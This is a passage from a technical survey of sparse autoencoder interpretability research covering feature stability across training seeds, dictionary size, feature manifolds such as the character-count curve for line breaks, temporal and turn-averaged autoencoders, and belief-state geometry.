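Comparing a run with several others still leaves many of its features unmatched. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and about 35 per cent of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature it was paired with in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words.

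Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, enough to estimate how often each individual feature returns. For feature $i$ of one run, with direction $d_i$, the *reappearance rate* is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. That leaves some 38 per cent in between, although they describe two distinct groups with few features between them. Elsewhere they give 45 and 8 per cent for the same layer and dictionary size, which would leave 47 per cent in between.

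Song and colleagues see their average of 0.80 as proof that consistent dictionaries are attainable, but it is the highest agreement they found after trying many settings. The most frequently active features had an average similarity of 0.96 to their partners, and the rarest only 0.51. A language model compared the labels of matched features and rated their closeness in meaning at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

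The last two rows of the table are for the same layer of the same model. The strict rule explains only part of the gap between them, because fewer than 10 per cent of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a decoder match above 0.7. Training length could also contribute. Lim and colleagues found that the stable share of the features they could classify rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. Like Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, they gave every run the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes runs easier to match, so the agreement might be lower if the order varied too.

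### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effect of removing a feature from a model with the effect of removing its match from another run instead. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the output was at most half the size of the first effect (a squared error of 0.25). Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed after Li shuffled the matches.

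A formula for the same error at the layer where the features are removed shows why so many matches fail. Let $c$ be the similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first's. The squared error is

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

The best possible value of $r$ is $c\rho$, which gives $E = 1 - c^2\rho^2$. If $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are always active together. An error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. In Li's experiments, this error at the layer predicted whether a pair would pass at the output in nearly 99 per cent or more of cases. A pair that barely meets the usual threshold of 0.7 will therefore rarely be interchangeable.

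Matching can still identify a feature's counterpart in another run. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, the activation strengths of a stable feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens. For the second-best match, the median was at most 0.03. The matched features represented the same thing, though an analyst could not necessarily swap one for the other in an attribution graph.

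### Sparsity and training choices

Agreement between runs tends to fall as autoencoders use more features per token. Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56 per cent with 128, and only 3.4 per cent with 256. Most features in the 256 dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder decline on GPT-2, from 62 per cent with 32 active features to 50 per cent with 80. This decline fits the theory of unique codes, whose conditions are harder to meet when more features are active.

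Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder, but researchers disagree about which type is most stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were the most stable. In those with an average of 62 active features, 81 per cent of features were stable and 0.3 per cent were unstable. However, they explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK autoencoders with 64 active features. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs with L1 than with TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse. They had tuned each design for agreement, and their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which lowered the average. Even if L1 does produce higher agreement, that would be weak evidence that the features are correct, because every run can learn the same merged atom for "animal" and "dog".

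Features can be more stable without making reconstruction worse. A JumpReLU autoencoder with 93 active features and a TopK autoencoder with 80 both accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but 4 per cent of the JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 12 per cent for TopK. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the main TopK setting until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

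Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on large weights to the loss. On Pythia-70M, this raised the strictly shared portion of live features from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but it also left most of the dictionary inactive. With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained live, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not test this against an ordinary autoencoder of that size.

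Analysts with only one dictionary can still estimate which of its features would reappear in another run. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run, including how often a feature is active and how much it improves the reconstruction. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. Frequency alone achieved 61 per cent. The best single statistic, at 82 per cent, was *neighbour crowding*, the average similarity of a feature to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in how to place its features. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many features.

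### What changes with dictionary size

Increasing dictionary size can raise or lower agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 8 to 5 per cent at one layer of GPT-2, but increased it from 6 to 47 per cent at the corresponding layer of Pythia-160M.

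Features also change when an analyst chooses a different dictionary size. In *feature splitting*, several specific features replace a general one. For example, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one had separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *absorption*, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. If different runs split or absorb features in different places, their dictionaries will disagree. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between seeds, because longer training increases both absorption and agreement between runs.

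In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). To test completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 without a close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for "make sure". Adding such features tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so that dictionary had been missing information. Adding a feature with a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice.

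Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several in the smaller ones, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To find out whether features had such parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions including those for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The sums had about four parts on average and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The experiment shows that features share parts, but the remaining 45 per cent might be specific to each feature, so it doesn't show that the Einstein feature consists only of those parts.

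Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Peng and colleagues find that many features in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. These findings are compatible because individual features can recur across sizes even though the full list changes.

Even with the dictionary fixed, a small change of wording can change which features are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used the same autoencoder to compare prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the features active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Matryoshka autoencoders showed similar trends, though they should have lost noticeably fewer features if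 absorption were the main reason. In middle layers, roughly 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. An analyst therefore can't conclude from an inactive feature that the model has stopped representing something.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

A feature can have a plausible label and still not reappear in another training run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and confirmed a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that features from such networks can receive convincing automatic labels. A random network still turns each token into a characteristic vector, so a feature can be active on one word without the network having learned what the word means. Reappearance rates did differ between the random network and the trained one. The trained model had many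 stable features, while nearly all of the random network's features disappeared over a wide range of similarity thresholds.

In the trained model, stable and unstable features tend to represent different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the unstable labels and 32 per cent of the stable ones. Many unstable features seem to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". The labels differed enough that GPT-5, given only a feature's label, correctly classified 88 out of 100 features as stable or unstable.

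Stable features also contribute more to the model's predictions than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and inserted the result into GPT-2. Stable features are active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so they removed four times as many unstable features. Removing stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the prediction of the next token. This is reassuring for work that depends on average behaviour, but it is less informative about rare situations, because a feature that matters only in legal citations would barely change the average loss on web text.

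If stable features matter most, an analyst could try to collect them from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of their autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief tuning on two million tokens, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It was slightly better at detecting known concepts and slightly worse on two tests that involve removing them. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than a randomly initialised one trained on the same number of tokens. But during tuning, some features of the pooled dictionary moved towards directions with lower reappearance rates, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

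### Subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Suppose that part of every activation lies in a plane. One run learns three features in this plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct any vector in the plane using at most two features with positive strengths. For example, a vector at 60° is one feature in the second run and the sum of two in the first. The closest features from the two runs have a similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual rule the runs share no features, even though both sets span the same plane.

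To check that this can happen, they trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were spread over the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 spread-out directions reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the features learned for the plane spanned similar subspaces in each run.

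GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. Unstable features filled about 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, while an equal number of stable features filled about 80 per cent. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well.

This makes the subspace a candidate for the identifiable unit, but it still has about 450 dimensions, 59 per cent of the 768. Even a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 59 per cent of the squared length of any direction. Finding the same 450 dimensions twice therefore narrows down a model's parts far less than finding the same plane twice. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way. The explanation also doesn't extend easily to stable features. If features could fall anywhere in a shared subspace on each run, a feature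 and its match would often be active on different tokens, but Lim and colleagues found that they are active on the same ones.

If an analyst finds a small recurring subspace, she can make claims about it that don't depend on the seed. Removing everything in the plane has the same effect whichever three features a run has learned, while the effect of removing a single feature depends on the run. Suppose exchanging the contents of the plane between two texts changed Alice's city from Paris to London. That result would hold for both dictionaries, but it would not show which directions in the plane stand for which cities, or whether the plane also contains Bob's city.

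A recurring subspace may still be divisible. Some concepts may need several dimensions, in which case the subspace is the right unit. But in the synthetic data, the plane contained 20 separate directions that the autoencoders had failed to isolate. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the stable features from the activations and clustering the remainder, but they had to know how many directions to look for. In a real model nobody knows that number, and comparing seeds can give the same result whether the subspace is a single unit or several that the dictionary has failed to separate.

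## Continuous variables and states that last many tokens

Some variables need several dimensions, so their subspaces recur as a whole. Others are hard to find because they contribute little at any one token, although the contribution lasts for many tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders handle both kinds badly, and researchers have tried to fix this by changing the autoencoder's inputs and what it is trained to predict.

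### Variables that need several dimensions

A single direction suits something that can be more or less present, such as praise. It doesn't suit the days of the week. If a model placed them along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, with day $k$ at

$$\big(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\big),$$

all neighbours are equally close, and rotating by a seventh of a turn always leads to the next day.

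In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differed mainly in the day of the week. The days formed a ring, as earlier work had found, while colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They call such curves and surfaces *manifolds* and propose that an activation is a sum of points, each on a different manifold. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

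The most detailed study of such a curve is about line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model must add up the lengths of all tokens since the last newline. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

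They averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could also predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so that result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along one direction.

To test the six dimensions, the researchers used a prompt whose last line has 42 characters, with an implied limit of 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model predicts a newline. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, only within those six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions harmed the model's predictions much more where the next token was a newline than elsewhere.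 The count therefore passes both of the basic tests for a variable.

The extra dimensions help the model compare the count with the line width. Suppose an attention head compares the count $i$ at the current token with the width $k$ at the last newline. If each lay along a single direction, the score would be proportional to $ik$, which has no peak near the end of the line. If both lie on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle, which gives a score of

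$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i + \delta - k)\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character. The score is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that shift it in this way, each by a different amount. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others resolve the ambiguity.

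The curve also appears in open models, though less clearly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes for the count reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The signal peaked between layers 3 and 18, depending on the model, whereas in Haiku it was already strong after layer 1. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20 per cent of the newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 64 per cent, perhaps because its training data contained more wrapped text. These tests involved no interventions, so they don't show that the open models use the curve.

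### How a dictionary tiles a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count in Haiku as a family of ten features. One was active when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, another when it had about 45 to 65, and so on. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Together, the ten features reconstructed the curve closely. Such a set is said to *tile* the curve because each feature covers one stretch of it.

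The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder might use many tiles. Suppose that the activations lie on a circle of radius one and that the atoms are evenly spaced around it. A point halfway between two atoms, which are an angle $\varphi$ apart, needs strengths that add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\varphi/2)}.$$

This L1 penalty is 1.41 with four atoms, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Each extra atom lowers it, but by less and less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders of these three sizes on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* and found such tilings. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of features.

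Michaud and colleagues worried that a large dictionary might use its features to tile common curves more finely and never learn rarer concepts. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curve with $n$ features falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the share of features that represent new concepts shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. Nobody knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a real model, and the problem may not arise. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling, probably because an encoder can only compare an inner product with a threshold. A point at distance 2 that is 60 degrees away from an atom has the same inner product with it as a point at distance 1 that is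 aligned with it, so a threshold can't pick out an arc.

On an evenly filled circle, a tiling works equally well when rotated, so the random seed can determine which rotation is learned, as with the three features in a plane described earlier. Bhalla and Fel's team suggest this as one explanation for unstable dictionaries. With more tiles, the disagreement can also go unnoticed. If one run has eight evenly spaced atoms and another has the same atoms rotated by 22.5°, the closest atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The usual threshold would count them as the same feature even though they respond to different arcs.

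Real data often break this symmetry. If the activations for the seven days lay at only seven points of a circle, the L1 penalty would be lowest with one atom at each point. The character count doesn't have such gaps, but it has a beginning. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve with very similar features, and they suspect that the start of the line anchors the tiling. They call the tiling "in some sense canonical", although some features split according to the line width. How arbitrary a tiling is therefore depends on the variable, and hue is more likely to be tiled arbitrarily than the character count.

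Even a perfectly repeatable tiling is only a list of values. Seven day features in a dictionary of 100,000 have no label that connects them, and because a text rarely mentions Monday and Thursday at the same token, looking for features that are active together won't reveal the group. Bhalla and Fel's team describe an alternative, which they call *capture*. A dictionary captures a curve if one small set $S$ of atoms reconstructs every point $h$ on it:

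$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(h)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In synthetic data with known curves, autoencoders captured the curves best with about four active features. With fewer, each curve split into pieces that belonged to unrelated groups of features. With many more, several redundant features responded to every point. Dictionaries trained on real models mostly showed a mix of these patterns. Fitting a statistical model of which features tend to occur together and which tend to exclude each other recovered groups that matched the true curves in the synthetic data. This method treats a tiled curve as one component without requiring a new autoencoder, but it becomes unreliable when a feature belongs to several curves.

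### Separating what the past predicts

A variable that lasts for many tokens raises a different problem, the assumption that the codes of different tokens are independent. *Priors in Time* derives this assumption from the loss. Minimising a reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ at each token is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under the prior assumption

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

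The factors are both separate and identical, so the autoencoder's expected number of concepts is the same at the start of a text as at the end. Activations fit neither assumption. A weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the current token, and activations occupy more dimensions as the text goes on.

Data can outweigh a prior's assumptions, and the codes of ordinary autoencoders do contain slow-changing information, though less than they could. The researchers split the activations into a slow and a fast half with equal energy and compared each half with the codes. On a scale where 1 means that both have the same pattern of similarities between tokens, the codes scored between 0.35 and 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half.

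Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, writes each activation as a predictable part plus a new part:

$$h_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big( \lVert h_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}) \Big)$$

An attention layer builds the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder then encodes the remainder as $z_{n,t}$. The sparsity constraint applies only to this new part, so a long-lasting variable and the current word no longer have to share a few active entries in the code.

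The method reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations on web text as accurately as BatchTopK did. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half of the signal and 0.18 with the fast half, while the new code showed the reverse. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if both belonged to the same event.

The separation depends on the predictor, and a more powerful one would move information from the new part to the predictable part. The attention layer also uses the current activation to decide which earlier tokens to draw on, so the past alone doesn't determine the predictable part. The predictable part isn't sparse, so it gives an analyst a smooth path through a story but no short list of variables. In Llama models, the new part sometimes took over completely during training until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK, and the method worked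 poorly in a deep layer.

### Features for whole passages

A temporal autoencoder keeps one sparse code per token but encourages some of the features to last. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features and train these to reconstruct as much as they can on their own, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. They then add a contrastive loss. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, its main term is

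$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

where $z$ contains only the high-level strengths and $s$ is cosine similarity. A mirror-image term swaps the two tokens. The loss is low if a token's code resembles that of its own predecessor more than those of other texts. Features that were always active at the same strength wouldn't help, because all similarities would then be 1 and the term would stay at $\log N$.

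On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features changed less from token to token than those of a Matryoshka autoencoder, and the reconstruction was about as good. The high-level features were also better for identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, most of the strongest features switched at the boundaries, although some remained active in the next text. On Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy at recognising the question by 0.11 but lowered it for parts of speech by 0.10.

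*Turn-averaged autoencoders* go further and give a whole turn of a conversation a single code. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations of all tokens in the turn and train an ordinary autoencoder on the result:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{h} - \hat{\bar{h}} \rVert^2$$

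Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn and $\hat{\bar h}$ is the reconstruction. In the earlier example, the word "Paris" contributed 2.0 at one token, and a record of Alice's city contributed 0.15 at each of 200 tokens. Averaged over those 200 tokens, the word's contribution falls to 0.01 and the record's stays at 0.15, so a method that keeps the largest strengths would now choose the record.

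In one example, an assistant stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the features of a token-level autoencoder concerned only digits and arithmetic. For each of 2,000 turns, a language model judged whether the turn-averaged features or the strongest token-level features described a summary of the turn more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged features 79.7 per cent of the time. When the model had to use a list of features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded with 95.0 per cent of the token-level lists but only 73.9 per cent of the turn-averaged lists, because averaging had removed the distinctive words.

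Averaging over turns also makes attribution graphs smaller. In a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. Der and colleagues traced repetitive nonsense in a 14-turn conversation back to features for jailbreak attempts and nuclear weapons in earlier turns. The token-level features they used for comparison led to "JSON" and chemical names instead. But the weights of turn-averaged edges agreed less well with the effects of interventions, and a node for a whole turn can't show where in the turn something happened.

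Wang and colleagues average over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text and ask what the code should predict. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the averages of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{y}(\mu)$ the autoencoder's output. Apart from a small term for dead features, two of their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2 \big).$$

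The first, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs its own input. The second, Cross-Chunk, predicts the neighbour, which rewards a shared subject more than particular wording.

In the random samples of features described earlier, 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's features represented stable concepts, compared with 17.2 per cent of BatchTopK's. Mean-Chunk also detected 66 per cent of backtracking passages without cue words, while BatchTopK and a temporal autoencoder each detected less than 5 per cent. On the original passages, which included cue words, the temporal autoencoder had the highest recall for reasoning. Cross-Chunk was best at matching two chunks from the same document when they had few words in common. Its top five candidates included the right chunk 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the temporal autoencoder.

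### Topics last, but states also change

Most of what these methods find is closer to a topic than to a state. A topic, a style or a kind of mistake is present throughout a passage. A state also has an update rule, which determines its next value from its present value and the new text. For example, if the text says that Alice moves from Paris to Madrid, the state that represents her location changes, even though the topic may stay the same.

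Averaging loses such a change. Suppose that a record contributes $0.15\, v_{\text{Paris}}$ at each of 100 tokens and $0.15\, v_{\text{Madrid}}$ at each of the next 100. The average is

$$0.075\, v_{\text{Paris}} + 0.075\, v_{\text{Madrid}},$$

and it would be the same if she had moved from Madrid to Paris. This is the problem of the plain sum again, with two moments in place of two people. The average might still contain other traces of the move, but it wouldn't contain her current city. Chunk-level training has a further limitation, because Wang and colleagues run the model on each chunk separately. If the first chunk names Alice's city and the second doesn't, the activations in the second can't contain it.

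Methods that keep a code for every token could track the move. In Temporal Feature Analysis, Madrid should appear in the new part when the text first mentions it and become predictable afterwards. A temporal autoencoder could have a high-level feature for each city that switches when the move happens. But the autoencoder's loss rewards any feature that stays constant across neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't distinguish Alice's city from the topic of travel.

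A lasting value doesn't have to be present at every token. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, where attention heads can look it up. The model uses both the line width and the character count throughout the document, but the character count changes at every token, so a loss that rewards constancy would penalize it. To establish that something is a state, an analyst would have to change its value at one point and check that later values follow from the changed value by the update rule.

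### Links between concepts over time

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, try to learn how concepts influence each other along with the concepts themselves. An activation is a linear mixture $h_t = A z_t$, and each concept obeys

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau > 0} \sum_j B_{ij,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{ij}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}.$$

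The matrices $B_\tau$ contain *time-delayed* links, from a concept $\tau$ tokens ago to one at the current token. $M$ contains *instantaneous* links between concepts at the same token, which must not form loops. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent across concepts and tokens.

Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this model comes with a proof that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. The proof requires the probability density of the concepts to be smooth and positive everywhere, and the past to affect their distribution in sufficiently varied ways. The links must also be sparse enough that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. To identify the direction of the links, any two concepts with an instantaneous link must also have different sets of time-delayed causes. Both results rely on information from the concepts' history, which unordered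 data lacks.

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_t \lVert \hat{\epsilon}_t \rVert_1 + \beta \Big( \sum_\tau \lVert \hat{B}_\tau \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat{M} \rVert_1 \Big)$$

The training objective rewards good reconstruction, small noise (what the links fail to predict) and few links. On synthetic data with up to 1,024 concepts, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier method with similar guarantees ran out of memory beyond 200 concepts.

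The guarantee doesn't carry over easily to language models. The theory assumes that concepts have smooth densities, but a concept that is exactly zero at most tokens, as sparse coding assumes, doesn't have one. The theory also assumes an invertible mixture. A dictionary of 768 concepts fits this assumption because Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, but most of the examples come from a dictionary of 3,072 concepts.

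To run tests where the answer was partly known, the researchers chose texts with regular patterns, such as court rulings in which "appeals" comes before "affirmed". Their score was the strongest link specific to such texts divided by the standard deviation of all links. For legal texts, the score was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary sparse codes. The penalty on links may explain part of this gap, because it sets most links to zero, which also reduces the standard deviation. The gap was much smaller for emails, with scores of 2.66 and 0.74.

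Other links in Pythia ran from words for nationalities to the nouns that follow them, and from official terms such as "senate" to verbs such as "deny". These links are plausible, but there is no independent list of true links to check them against. They may reflect which words tend to follow each other in English more than how the model computes. The links are also the same for every text, which is a serious limitation for states. To replace Paris with Madrid, the model could use a negative link from the word "Madrid" to the record of Paris, but that link would act just as strongly if Bob had moved instead. Making the update depend on who moved requires some kind of multiplication, which a linear model lacks.

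### States with a known answer

Artificial languages make it possible to check a proposed state, because the person who designs the language knows the right value at every token. Nesting depth, the number of brackets still open, is a simple example. In the sequence

( ( ) )

the depth is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The update rule adds one for an opening bracket and subtracts one for a closing bracket.

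A transformer doesn't have to store the depth and update it. An attention head can give equal weight to all $t$ tokens so far, count each opening bracket as $+1$ and each closing bracket as $-1$, and obtain

$$\frac{\text{depth}}{t}.$$

At a depth of 2, the depth divided by the number of tokens is 0.5 after four tokens and 0.25 after eight. A later layer can use a direction that carries this ratio to compute the depth, but it also has to take the position into account. With two types of bracket, the state has to include the order of the open brackets as well, because "( [" and "[ (" have the same depth but need a different closing bracket next.

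Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers that had learned formal languages. Interpretable features often emerged, but the results depended heavily on the training settings. Some features that correlated with a property of the input had no causal effect on the model's behavior.

In a hidden Markov process, the state is uncertain even to a perfect observer. A hidden machine moves at random between a few states and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on its state. The best way to predict the next token is to keep track of a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $b$ is the current belief, written as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

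$$b' = \frac{b\, T^{(x)}}{b\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries.

Suppose a machine has states A and B. At each step, it produces "0" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and "1" otherwise, then switches state with probability 0.1. Starting from 0.5, the belief that the machine is in A rises to 0.74 after "0" and falls to 0.43 after "0 1". After "1 0" it is 0.57. The two sequences contain the same tokens but give different beliefs, so a model can't compute the right belief from token counts alone and has to take order into account.

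When a process has three hidden states, each belief about them consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the tokens of such a process, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, although the training data did not include the hidden states. In another process, different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token. The combined activations of several layers still distinguished these beliefs, so the model kept information useful only for predicting later tokens.

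The component here is a plane whose points have a known meaning. An autoencoder that tiled the plane would split it into many pieces. But fitting the linear map requires the correct beliefs as labels, which nobody has for English text. The regression also doesn't show that the model uses the beliefs.

*Priors in Time* tests a large language model on a known structure, a random walk on a small graph whose nodes are ordinary words such as "apple" and "car". After enough steps, Gemma 2 2B predicts words that are neighbours of the current one in the graph, which it must have inferred from the prompt alone. Of the codes compared, only the predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis clearly reproduced the layout of the graph. Replacing this part at the last token with that of another node made the model predict the other node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes, and no other code allowed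 such an edit. However, the current node is the last word in the prompt, so the model can read this state from the text and doesn't have to carry it forward.

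## How a vector can encode which item fills which role

A network that tracks Alice's city must also represent that the city is hers. A plain sum of vectors can't do this, but encodings that mark which item goes where can. A *role* is a position in a structure, such as subject or object, and a *filler* is the item that occupies it. "Alice sees Bob" and "Bob sees Alice" have the same roles and fillers but pair them differently.

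### Four encodings and their features

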